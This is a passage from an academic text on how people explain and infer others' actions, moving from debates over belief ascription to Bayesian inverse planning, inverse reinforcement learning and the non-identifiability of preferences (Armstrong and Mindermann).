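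Malle and colleagues defend their rule by arguing that it makes no sense to say that Anne asked Ben to dinner in return for his help painting her room, and then add that she didn't know about his help. Someone who cites his help must therefore assume that Anne was aware of it.

Yet Malle and colleagues explain people's accounts of their own actions differently. They say that a woman who turns on a sprinkler because the plants are dry is thinking about the plants and doesn't normally represent her own belief as a belief, so she explains her action by saying "because the plants were dry". They agree with Perner and Roessler about what goes on in her mind, but still count her answer as a belief. They assume that an observer does represent the woman's belief, though it isn't obvious why the observer must if she can also see the dry plants.

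### Peters's test

Peters accepts that people often leave out mental verbs but argues that they still ascribe beliefs. He considers three arguments by Perner and his co-authors for the opposite view.

One argument comes from giving advice. If a woman asks where to find something, you help her by telling her where it is, not where she believes it is. Peters replies that advising someone is different from explaining what she does. He is right, because you might have to explain why she looked in an empty box, even though you would never advise her to look there.

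Another argument starts from how people decide what to do. If you remember that there is a staff meeting at two and want to know whether to leave now, you check the time, not your beliefs about it. Peters replies that this example concerns your own actions, and that you may explain other people's differently. Perner and Esken claim that we see other people as acting just as we do, but the example can't establish that.

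Adults find it natural to explain actions by facts, as in the baker's case, but Peters thinks these explanations are shorthand. He tests this by denying that the person has the relevant belief or intention. We can say that a woman is running towards a train because that's the way to catch it. If we add "but she doesn't believe it", the explanation no longer works. Nor does it work to say that she is calling her boss to give notice but doesn't intend to give notice. Peters concludes that whoever gave the original explanation had implicitly ascribed the belief or intention.

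There may be a simpler explanation of why the denials sound wrong. "The car started because she turned the key, but the battery was flat" also sounds wrong, because turning the key can't start a car with a flat battery. Yet people explain why cars start without thinking about the battery. Similarly, it may be that someone can run because the train is leaving only if he believes it is leaving. A person who explains his running this way would then have to give up the explanation if he lacked that belief, but she needn't have thought about the belief beforehand.

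Peters compares his examples to Moore's paradox, which concerns remarks such as "It's raining, but I don't believe it". The comparison doesn't help his argument much, because someone who says that it's raining is talking about the weather, even though she can't sensibly add that she doesn't believe it.

Peters also notes that it sounds wrong to say that Jane called her husband because she was late for dinner, but that she didn't know she was late. By his test, people who cite a fact to explain an action implicitly ascribe knowledge as well as belief. This fits the view of some philosophers that a fact can be someone's reason only if she knows it. It is also consistent with Roessler and Perner's account, since their fuller explanation of Max's umbrella includes "as he realizes".

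A defender of teleology might suggest that the explainer considers only how things are from Jane's point of view, without using the concept of belief. Peters replies that the explainer must have ascribed a belief, because the word "believe" is what makes the denial sound odd. But being aware that one is late involves believing it, so a listener can notice the conflict even if the speaker had thought only about what Jane could see on the clock.

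The test shows that adults withdraw an explanation when they learn that the agent was unaware of the fact they cited. A pure teleologist would see no reason to do so, which means that adults don't rely on pure teleology even when they mention only facts. If "implicit ascription" means just this readiness to withdraw, Peters is right, and Perner and Roessler can agree with him. But the test doesn't establish the stronger claim that people think about Max's belief every time they say he took an umbrella because it was raining.

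### Explaining oneself and explaining others

Peters also argues from differences between how people explain their own actions and other people's. Perner and his colleagues say that we understand someone else's action through essentially the same practical reasoning that we use to decide what to do. Peters infers from this that the two kinds of explanation should look alike. Malle and colleagues combined nine studies with over 1,300 participants and found three reliable differences. When explaining their own actions, people gave relatively more reasons and fewer causal histories (d = 0.69, between a medium and a large effect by the usual convention). Their reasons were more often beliefs and less often desires (d = 0.40), and they more often left out the mental verb when citing a belief (d = 0.45).

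One could reply that observers often don't know the facts the agent was responding to. Peters answers that people who know the agent well should then explain her actions more as she does, and he cites a study in which such people gave no more reasons than strangers did. But even a friend who knows Jane well may not know what happened that evening if they weren't there.

Other results fit the reply better. When people explained what someone close to them had done in a conflict, they gave relatively more beliefs than strangers who explained the same behaviour (d = 0.52), although they gave no greater share of reasons. In the study of puzzling actions, observers who had been present when a stranger acted left out the mental verb as often as people explaining their own actions. One said that about 15 people had come out to help an elderly lady because she was hurt. Perner and Esken would expect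 people to talk this way when they share a scene with the agent. However, the comparison includes only 14 people who explained a stranger's action, and Malle and colleagues can account for the result too. In their view, "she thought" often signals that the speaker doubts the belief or wasn't there to check it, so an observer who saw the injured lady has little reason to add such a phrase.

How people explain an action also depends on the impression they want to give. Observers who were asked to make a stranger look good gave an average of 1.81 reasons, compared with 1.04 from observers who had no such instruction. Both groups had heard only a recording of the stranger's story. The instructed observers made more effort to work out or make up what the stranger might have had in mind, and so gave reasons they would otherwise have kept to themselves or never looked for.

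### What people say and how they work it out

The abstract of *Actor-observer asymmetries in explanations of behavior* (2007) distinguishes the words of an explanation from the concepts they express. Neither shows how the speaker arrived at the explanation. An observer who mentalizes may still mention only a fact. She might see Max glance out of the window, infer that he has noticed the rain, and say "because it's raining" since her listener doesn't know about the weather. Another observer might reason from the fact that it's raining to Max's having a good reason to take an umbrella, and only then mention a belief by saying "he thinks he'll get wet".

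Peters argues against the claim that adults explain actions mainly by facts and rarely by mental states. He leaves open a weaker position, that adults often do both, and suggests that thinking about what people ought to do, given their goals, may be part of mentalizing. The weaker position fits the evidence better than either extreme. Adults clearly ascribe beliefs when they explain mistakes, but Malle's counts don't show that they do so whenever they cite a fact, such as the weather, to explain an action.

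Malle and colleagues note that observers seem to infer a person's goal from a single action more quickly and easily than they infer her beliefs. An observer who says "to catch the train" may therefore have used the goal-based model, without thinking about the woman's mind or the value of arriving on time.

More counting won't distinguish between these possibilities, because the researchers would still have to decide how to classify explanations that cite only a fact. An experiment could instead vary what the observer and the agent know. For example, participants could see rain outside while Max, who has spent the day in a windowless office, can't. Max picks up an umbrella on his way to a colleague's desk, and participants have to explain why, some of them under time pressure. If adults start from the facts and consider the agent's view only afterwards, those under time pressure should cite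 the rain more often. A supporter of the belief-desire model could object that hurried people credit Max with their own knowledge, so the experimenters would also have to ask participants whether Max knew about the rain. If people cite the rain and then immediately say he couldn't have known about it, it would be hard to argue that they had ascribed the belief to him all along.

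## Inferring a goal by assuming efficient action

An adult who sees a woman running along a station platform and concludes that she wants to catch the train has inferred a goal from an action. Since the mid-2000s, cognitive scientists have tried to specify the calculation behind such inferences and test how closely people follow it. They took the mathematics from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Their main assumption, which Gergely and Csibra think infants also make, is that agents reach their goals without wasting much effort.

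### Planning as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is a mathematical description of a situation in which someone makes one choice after another. It has five parts:

- The states, written *s*. A state covers everything about the present that affects what can happen next, such as where Max is and whether it is raining.
- The actions, *a*, that are open to the agent in each state.
- The transition probabilities, *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), which give the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*.
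- The reward, *r*(*s*, *a*), a number for how good or bad it is for the agent to take action *a* in state *s*. A cost is a negative reward.
- The discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. In golf, the state includes where the ball lies, an action is a choice of club and shot, and each stroke has a cost of 1. The transition probabilities describe where the ball may land, which for a difficult shot is almost anywhere.

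A policy, π(*a* | *s*), gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The value of a state, *V*(*s*), is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from then on. An action also has a value:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × (the expected value of the next state)

An action can have a high value even if its immediate reward is low. Going back upstairs for an umbrella takes Max some effort and gives him nothing at that moment, but it keeps him dry on his walk. An ideal planner always takes the action with the highest value, *Q*.

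### From an action to a goal

To plan is to start with a goal and work out what to do. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposes that observers infer goals by inverse planning, which means starting with what someone did and working out which goal would have led her to do it.

The observer first needs a rule for how agents choose. If she assumed that Max always takes the best action, one careless step would rule out his real goal. Baker and colleagues therefore use the softmax rule, under which better actions are more likely but no possible action has a probability of zero:

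probability of an action ∝ exp(β × its value)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp is the exponential function. The number β represents how reliably the agent picks the better action. If β is 0, he chooses at random, and if it is very large, he almost never makes a mistake.

The observer then applies Bayes' rule:

probability of a goal, given the actions ∝ probability of the actions, given the goal × prior probability of the goal

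In an invented example, Max comes out of his bedroom and turns left along a corridor. Reaching the kitchen takes 2 units of effort in total if he turns left and 6 if he turns right. Reaching the study takes 4 if he turns left and 3 if he turns right. The value of each turn is the negative of the effort, and before seeing him turn, the observer thinks the two goals are equally likely.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0 |
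|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of turning left if he wants the kitchen | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.5 |
| Chance of turning left if he wants the study | 0.269 | 0.378 | 0.5 |
| Chance that he wants the kitchen, given that he turned left | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The less efficient she assumes Max to be, the less she learns from his turning left. At β = 0 she learns nothing and keeps her prior belief about his goal. Her prior matters at other values of β too. If she had initially thought the study four times as likely as the kitchen, then at β = 1 she would put the chance that he wants the kitchen at 0.48 instead of 0.79.

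She would have learned more from a right turn. At β = 1, the study would then be 98 per cent likely to be the goal, because turning right would be a bad mistake for someone who wants the kitchen, whereas turning left adds only 1 unit to the trip to the study.

She can't measure β separately from the costs. If she doubled every cost and halved β, all the probabilities would stay the same. A man who hates walking but chooses carelessly therefore looks the same as one who minds it less and chooses with more care.

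### Guessing where an alien is going

Baker and colleagues tested inverse planning in three experiments with short films of a dot moving through a simple maze. They told participants that each dot was an intelligent alien. In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 films that stopped partway and rated how likely it was that the alien was heading for each of three marked goals. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the route and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien complete up to four journeys and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place.

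The researchers compared people's average ratings with four models. In the first, the alien has one fixed goal. In the second, it can change its goal on the way, and in the third, it can have one stop to make before its final goal. The fourth is a simple rule of thumb, based only on the latest move, that the alien is going to whatever it just moved towards. The table gives the correlations, calculated in a way that guards against overfitting.

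| Model | Judging the goal as the alien moves | Judging it in hindsight | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the rule of thumb did almost as well as the best planning model, though the difference was statistically reliable (p = 0.032). The two make the same prediction for most films, because an alien usually moves towards its goal. They differ mainly when there is a gap in the wall. Going through the gap was the quickest way to goal B, while going round the end of the wall was a good way to goal A. When an alien had gone round the wall and its latest steps would have suited either goal, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. They seem to have reasoned that an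 alien heading for B would have used the gap. The rule of thumb can't capture this, because it uses only the latest move.

The third experiment provides clearer evidence against the rule of thumb. Some aliens went out of their way to pass through the same unmarked spot from several starting places, and people came to expect the next journey to pass through it too. An observer could explain any route by supposing enough stops, just as she could explain every wrong turn Max takes by inventing an errand. The planning model avoids this by giving a goal with a stop a lower prior probability, so a stop becomes the better explanation only if the detour is long or is repeated several times.

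No single model did best in all three experiments, and the researchers fitted β separately each time, settling on 2 in the first, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. This flexibility makes the high correlations less impressive. Baker and colleagues partly answer this worry by showing that in each experiment, the model that best matched people's judgements also gave the films the highest probability. People may therefore consider different kinds of goal depending on the behaviour they are watching. But the participants did not have to work out that the dots were agents, and in the first two experiments they knew where the possible goals were.

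### What inverse planning takes from the goal-based model

Baker and colleagues present their model as a formal version of Gergely and Csibra's scheme. In the model, the alien's actions depend on its goal and its surroundings, and its beliefs are not represented separately. The observer relies on her own knowledge of the surroundings and assumes that the alien plans around the walls she can see. Baker and colleagues describe this as the special case in which the agent can see everything relevant, so its beliefs always match the world.

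The main departure from Gergely and Csibra's principle is that explanation becomes a matter of degree. When Max walks three miles for an umbrella instead of wearing his raincoat, "to stay dry" becomes a less probable explanation, whereas their principle would rule it out. It may still be the best explanation if every other goal is more far-fetched.

The difference helps to explain why infants who had seen the small circle jump for no visible reason later looked equally long at the jump and the straight path. In an earlier paper, *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe ran a similar scene through their model. When an obstacle had made the detour necessary, the model gave the straight path a much higher probability than the curved one. When there had been no obstacle, the most probable explanation was that the agent wanted to reach its target by way of a particular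 point, so the model gave the two paths about the same probability, which fits the infants' equal looking.

The same paper reports that adults also reason this way. Sixteen people watched a mouse run to a piece of cheese from four starting places. In one set of runs the mouse took fairly direct paths, and in the other it always went through the same spot in the middle of the box. The first run was identical in both sets, and people at first expected the mouse to go straight to the cheese from a new place. With each further run through the middle, they became more confident that it would go that way again.

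However, the researchers had to decide in advance to include "by way of a particular point" in the list of possible goals. The same calculation would give a different answer with a different list.

Inverse planning also doesn't solve the problem that carrying an umbrella in the rain is an efficient way to get the umbrella wet. If Max would be equally likely to carry it whether he wanted to get it wet or to stay dry himself, only the observer's prior favours staying dry. Bayes' rule works the same way whether the observer bases her prior on how often people pursue each goal or on how worthwhile each goal seems.

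### From a list of goals to any reward

In this kind of inverse planning, the observer chooses from a list of goals. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) replaces the list with all possible reward functions. A goal is then a simple kind of reward function. If Max's goal is to reach the kitchen, every step has a negative reward until he gets there, and the reward is zero afterwards. Other reward functions can represent trade-offs, such as how much further he would walk to avoid a hill.

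Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour in 2000. They assumed that the agent's policy was optimal and asked which rewards would make it so. Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, give the condition these rewards must meet, which is that in every state the agent's chosen action has at least as much expected value as any alternative. Many reward functions meet this condition, so Ng and Russell preferred those under which departing from the policy would lose the most expected value, and they added a penalty to keep the rewards small.

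Real people don't follow a perfect policy, and a method that assumes they do can go wrong when they make mistakes. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and his colleagues introduced maximum entropy IRL, which allows for noisy behaviour. They described routes by features such as distance, and gave each feature a weight. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of this field and its counterpart in economics, describe the procedure in its later form, which comes to this:

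1. Start with a guess at the weights and work out the values of all the actions.
2. Use the softmax rule to work out how someone with those values would behave, and what features her routes would have on average.
3. Compare these averages with the routes people really took, adjust the weights to reduce the difference, and repeat.

For example, if Max's walks include one hill on average and the current weights predict three, the next round penalises hills more heavily. Many policies would match the averages, and the method picks the most random of them, to avoid assuming anything about Max beyond what the averages require. The 2008 version treated chance events as if the agent could choose them, which made people look too fond of risk. Ziebart and his colleagues corrected this in 2010.

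Economists had been working on the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust show that the two fields arrived at nearly the same equations, including the softmax rule, but explain the randomness differently. In the economists' version, Max always does what is best for him. He seems unpredictable only because the observer can't see everything that affects him, such as a stiff shoulder that makes an umbrella awkward to carry today. If these hidden influences follow a particular probability distribution, his choices will follow the softmax rule exactly. In maximum entropy methods, the agent acts as if it valued variety for its own sake, which Rawat and Rust find hard to justify as a description of people.

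On the economists' reading, a low β means that the observer knows little about what motivates Max, not that he is inefficient. Either way she learns less from each action, so the distinction may not matter if she only wants to know where he is going. It matters a lot if she wants to help him, because she might correct a mistake but should leave alone a choice he had a good reason to make.

Economists and engineers also infer rewards for different purposes. Economists want to predict how people will behave under untried policies. In one study that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under very high taxes on new cars, then calculated how they would respond to lower ones. Engineers more often want a machine that can do what an expert does. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a 2024 Google Maps project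 in which Matt Barnes and his colleagues fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The function reflects how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and using it to recommend routes improved route quality worldwide by 16 to 24 per cent.

Route choice suits these methods well. The observer can be fairly confident about where each road leads, because anyone can look it up, and she has an enormous number of journeys to learn from.

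### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Observing more journeys would not settle what the travellers want, even if the observer knew exactly what they believed and how they chose. The simplest example of the problem is a reward of zero for everything. If nothing matters to Max, every action is equally good, so the zero reward meets Ng and Russell's condition whatever policy he follows.

The softmax rule excludes the zero reward in most cases. If every state offers the same number of actions, someone who cared about nothing would choose among them at random, and Max doesn't. But the rule does not single out one reward. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can infer only the differences between the values of actions from a policy. Suppose Max takes an umbrella on nine rainy mornings out of ten. If β is 1, taking it must be worth about 2.2 more to him than leaving it, because the natural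 logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. The observer can't tell whether he finds both options pleasant or both a nuisance. This ambiguity arises in every state because there is one more reward to infer than there are independent choice probabilities.

A more surprising kind of ambiguity arises when rewards at different times cancel out. Take any function *h* that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to:

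*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × (the expected value of *h* in the next state) − *h*(*s*)

In 1999 Ng and two colleagues showed that this change, called potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy as it was. Suppose *h* is 5 for the hallway and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 0.9. Max then gets a bonus of 4.5 for any step into the hallway and loses 5 on his next move. Since a loss one step later counts for nine-tenths as much, the two cancel, and he has no more reason than before to go through the hallway. An observer watching him at home therefore can't tell whether he likes entering the hallway and dislikes the move after it, or doesn't care about the hallway.

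The cancellation depends on where each action leads. If the observer has attached the bonus to opening the hallway door, and a builder then rearranges the house so that the door opens onto the garden, Max still gets the 4.5 but no longer loses it afterwards. The observer would then wrongly predict that he will go out of his way to open that door. Two rewards can therefore fit everything Max has done so far and still lead to different predictions about what he will do when circumstances change.

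Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which β is 1 and the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that Max takes it. This always fits his behaviour perfectly. In this model, he considers only the present moment and likes each action exactly as much as he is inclined to do it. He therefore takes umbrellas because he likes taking them, not to stay dry. The model also implies that he would be just as likely to take an umbrella he knew was full of holes, because its predictions don't depend on the consequences of his actions.

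The most direct way to choose between such rewards is to change the circumstances and see what he does. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that an observer can recover an agent's rewards up to a constant by watching it in two environments that differ enough in where actions lead. The experiment with the jumping circle used a similar idea. While the obstacle was there, the circle's behaviour was consistent both with wanting to reach the large circle and with liking to jump, and only removing the obstacle could show which explanation was right.

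Economists can rarely change people's environment to see how they respond, so they usually assume that they know the reward for one action in each state. In a study of people who read serialized fiction online, for instance, the researchers set the reward for abandoning the story to zero and measured all other rewards relative to it. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even though the model still fits the behaviour perfectly. Some predictions about new circumstances are the same under every set of rewards that fits the behaviour, and those are the ones an observer can trust.

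### Whether a reward is a goal, a desire or an intention

Researchers disagree about what a reward function represents in ordinary terms. Ruiz-Serra and Harré treat it as a representation of the agent's desires because it drives the agent's behaviour. In the mouse study, Baker and colleagues equate a simple desire with a goal, which they define as a state of the world that the agent will act to bring about. Others speak of intentions, as in the title of a 2011 paper on IRL by Monica Babes-Vroman and colleagues, "Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions".

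None of these words means exactly the same as "reward function". A goal is a single state of affairs, whereas a reward function ranks everything the agent might do. A desire is one motive among several, so Max can want to stay in bed and still get up. A reward function is closer to the balance of all his desires than to any one of them. It also need not describe anything in his mind, since an observer can use one to summarize his behaviour without finding out what he wants, as the logarithm example shows.

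Intentions differ from rewards because they persist. If walking to the concert and taking the bus have the same value for Max, a planner that applied the softmax rule afresh at every step might set off for the bus stop and turn back. The model that did best in the first maze experiment has a similar persistence built in, because the alien keeps its goal from one step to the next unless it happens to change it. The goal in Baker and colleagues' model is much like an intention in Michael Bratman's sense, although the alien never has to make a decision and stick to it.

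### Coffee, milk and then a scone

Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, argue that earlier models of this kind don't clearly distinguish desires, goals and intentions, and they propose a model that does. One desire may correspond to several goals, since someone who wants breakfast can cook it or go to a café. The model builds complicated desires from simple ones with "and", "or" and "then". For example, a man may want either coffee and milk or just tea, and then a scone. An intention is one ordered way of satisfying the desire. The man has three possible intentions: tea, coffee then milk, or milk then coffee, each followed by a scone. The model assumes that he tends to choose the one that takes the least effort and carry it out efficiently.

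A reward that depends only on where he is can't represent this desire, because it would make the scone equally rewarding before and after the coffee. In a Markov decision process, earlier events matter only if the current state includes them, so the state has to include what he has already bought.

Suppose that an agent goes to place A and then to place C, and that the opposite order would have been just as easy. The agent may have wanted to visit A before C, or to visit both in either order. With the first desire, the agent would always go to A first, but with the second, only half the time. If these are the only two possibilities and were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the order mattered is now two-thirds. It rises to four-fifths if the agent does the same thing the next day. In general, the more equally easy ways there are to satisfy a desire, the less that desire explains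 why the agent chose a particular one.

People reasoned in a similar way. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues showed 33 participants 19 pictures of routes, each covering one or two days, and asked how strongly they believed that the agent had each of three desires. The model's predictions correlated at 0.92 with participants' ratings. The correlation was 0.80 for a simpler model, in which any desire that the route satisfied was possible and those with shorter descriptions were more probable. The difference was only just statistically reliable, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.009 to 0.18. When participants saw the same order twice, they became more confident that the order mattered, as the full model predicts and the simpler one does not.

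The test favoured the full model because people only ever rated the three desires to which it assigned the highest probability. The study therefore couldn't reveal explanations that people find natural but the model rates as less probable. The researchers also left out inefficient routes and assumed that the agent knew where everything was. If a man went to the far café first because he had forgotten about the near one, the model would infer that he preferred the far one or cared about the order.

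## Telling what people want from what they believe

An observer who allows that people make mistakes, such as forgetting the near café, has to work out together what someone wants and believes, because that person's actions depend on both.

### Two explanations of one choice

The numbers in this example are invented. The right cupboard contains chocolate and the left one contains biscuits. Max goes to the left one. Before he moved, the observer thought there was a 0.8 chance that he wanted chocolate and a 0.2 chance that he wanted biscuits. Whichever he wanted, she thought there was a 0.3 chance that he had the two cupboards mixed up. Nine times in ten, he goes to the cupboard that he thinks contains what he wants.

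| What Max wants and believes | Chance beforehand | Chance of going left | Product | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants chocolate, correct about the cupboards | 0.56 | 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.14 |
| Wants chocolate, has them reversed | 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.216 | 0.53 |
| Wants biscuits, correct about the cupboards | 0.14 | 0.9 | 0.126 | 0.31 |
| Wants biscuits, has them reversed | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

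The products add up to 0.404, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The chance that Max wants chocolate has fallen from 0.8 to 0.67, but chocolate is still the better guess. The chance that he is mistaken has risen from 0.3 to 0.55.

An observer using the goal-based model assumes that his beliefs are true, so she has only two possibilities to compare. Wanting chocolate gets 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08, and wanting biscuits gets 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. She therefore puts the chance that he wants chocolate at 0.31. She saw the same action and started with the same view of his tastes, but reaches the opposite conclusion.

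Before he moved, the observer treated his wants and beliefs as independent. Now she treats them as dependent, with a 0.79 chance that he is mistaken if he wants chocolate and only a 0.05 chance if he wants biscuits. Anything she learns about his beliefs will therefore change her view of his wants, and vice versa.

Watching Max repeat the same action hardly helps the observer tell what he wants. Suppose he sets off for the left cupboard every evening, but someone always calls him away before he can open it. The observer soon rules out the two cases in which he would go left only by a slip. In the other two, he wants chocolate and is mistaken, or he wants biscuits and is correct. Both make going left equally likely every time, so the odds between them stay at 0.24 to 0.14. As she keeps watching, the probability that he wants chocolate settles at 0.63.

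She can separate the two cases by finding out what he has seen. If Max put the chocolate in the left cupboard himself and was out when someone swapped the contents, she might raise the chance that he has them reversed to 0.95, and the chance that he wants chocolate becomes 0.96. If he watched someone stock the cupboards this morning, she might lower the chance of a mistake to 0.02, and the chance that he wants chocolate falls to 0.34. If Buttelmann and his colleagues are right, 18-month-olds use the same kind of evidence when they help a man at an empty box.

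The observer could also let Max open the door. If Max sees the biscuits and then crosses to the other cupboard, he does so knowing what is in each, and the chance that he wants chocolate rises to 0.95.

### The student and the food trucks

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested how closely people's judgements follow this kind of calculation. In its main example, a hungry student leaves his office. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

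People conclude that he likes Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and that he probably expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. An observer who considers only the real scene can't explain his walk well, because the truck he was looking for isn't there.

The model uses a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent doesn't know everything about the present state. He gives each possible state a probability and revises it as he sees more. The observer assumes that the agent sees whatever is in his line of sight. She then uses inverse planning, with a small penalty for each step he takes, but compares combinations of tastes and starting beliefs instead of goals alone.

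In the first experiment, 16 people watched films of such walks and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had thought was in the far spot. In the second, 176 people saw a route but not the three food carts, and had to work out where the carts were. They knew that the agent preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that either of his two favourite carts might be closed. On one route he looked north, went west and came back north. Participants strongly favoured placing the Burmese cart in the north and the Afghan one in the west. This makes sense if he found the Afghan cart closed, since otherwise he would have stayed there or gone on to look in the east.

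The researchers compared the full model with three simpler ones. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average judgements, calculated as in the maze experiments.

| Model | What the student wants | What he believed | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Beliefs always true | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
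| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model without false beliefs did worse even on what the student wants. We would expect this from the cupboard example, where a wrong assumption about Max's beliefs led to a wrong conclusion about his tastes. A model that left out the effort of walking also did worse, so the principle of efficiency still matters when the observer considers beliefs.

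The results for beliefs are less impressive. A rule based on which way the student moved, with weights fitted to people's answers, matched their judgements about his beliefs as well as the full model did. But the rule failed on the other two tasks and needed new weights for the second experiment. The high correlation for wants also reflects differences between seven broad types of walk. Within each type, the model's predictions were almost unrelated to people's ratings of what the student wanted (partial r = 0.07).

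Participants had a good deal of help, because the display showed what the student could see at every step, the kind of evidence that separates wants from beliefs in the cupboard example. The researchers also asked directly about the student's beliefs, so the study doesn't show that people think about beliefs unprompted. The study also doesn't distinguish the belief-desire model from teleology-in-perspective, because a participant could have reasoned that if the Mexican truck had been there, the student would have had good reason to walk round the building.

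Baker and colleagues excluded five of their 78 scenarios because the routes didn't fit a rational agent. They suggest that people may plan well when they walk somewhere to get food, and that observers who assume so will usually be right. In other settings, observers may credit people with more rationality than those people have. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, 2012), a doctoral thesis on earlier versions of the model, likewise describes rationality as something people expect of one another but may not always show.

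### A planner for every reward

The food-truck model allows for false beliefs but keeps a fixed rule for how wants and beliefs lead to action. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer if she doesn't know the rule either. They call this rule a planner, and it covers everything that comes between a person's rewards and behaviour, including biases and mistakes.

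Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an observer who knows exactly what Max would do in every situation, so she has nothing left to learn by watching him. She looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce this behaviour. They point out that she can pick any reward function she likes, because there is always some planner that turns it into what Max does.

Suppose Max takes an umbrella whenever it rains. Besides the obvious explanation, she could adopt any of these:

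- Max cares about nothing, and his planner makes him take an umbrella in the rain whatever he wants.
- Max gets a reward for doing exactly what he does, and he always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Max loves getting wet, and he always does the opposite of what would be best for him.

The last explanation comes from a method that works for any planner and reward that fit the behaviour. If we reverse the reward and have the planner reverse it again before acting, the behaviour stays the same.

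Watching Max in new surroundings can help with the ambiguity that reward shaping causes, but not with this one, because the observer already knows what he would do in any surroundings. This ambiguity creates a large practical risk when a machine uses its guess about someone's reward to act on his behalf. The machine's "regret" is how far it falls short of the best it could have done for him. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits his behaviour would give it at least half the worst possible regret.

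Some of the rival explanations are ordinary. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one possible hand can beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, which ends the hand. Perhaps she wants the money and is judging by the cards, so she expects to win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and is judging by his confidence, so she expects to lose. The two explanations give her opposite aims and expectations but predict the same move, as with Max at the left cupboard.

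### Why simplicity doesn't help

It is natural to reply that the explanation in which Max hates being dry and always acts against his own interests is absurdly complicated. Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, a measure called Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument runs as follows:

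1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward that fit can work out the behaviour by applying one to the other, which takes only a short extra program. So no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Another short program can turn the behaviour into each of the strange explanations. For example, it can define a reward of 1 for whatever Max does and 0 for anything else. So these explanations are about as simple as any that fit.
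3. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes little more than two minus signs. So a sensible explanation of Max's behaviour and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann add that a sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is probably more complicated than the strange ones, because it has to describe his biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be greater for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated. Even if they are wrong, we can't use simplicity to choose between a sensible reward and its opposite.

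The proof holds only for programming languages in which the basic steps of the argument are easy to write. The length of a program depends on the language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is very short. The proof is also specific to Kolmogorov complexity, as Rohin Shah noted in his introduction to a less technical post by Armstrong, republished on the AI Alignment Forum. Shah thought that other ways of favouring simple explanations would probably fail too.

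Readers of the post objected that obvious further assumptions might be enough. One suggested requiring the planner to be good at getting the reward. This rules out the explanation in which Max always acts against his own interests, but not the one in which he is rewarded for doing exactly what he does, since he then gets as much reward as possible. The reader therefore suggested also requiring the reward to be simple. He then saw that this would favour simple goals that people pursue only as a means to something else. Max often needs money, but an observer who concluded that he wanted nothing else would be wrong.

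Another reader had gone to the kitchen, picked up a knife and made a sandwich. He argued that this one example already rules out the strangest explanations, because they imply that he would have preferred to stab himself or didn't care which he did. Armstrong replied that any particular reward is easy to reject but too many others remain. The reader is right that the result doesn't make the task hopeless, as Armstrong and Mindermann also say. But his example works only because he and everyone else already knew, before he made the sandwich, that people rarely want to stab themselves.

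### Assumptions that narrow the choice

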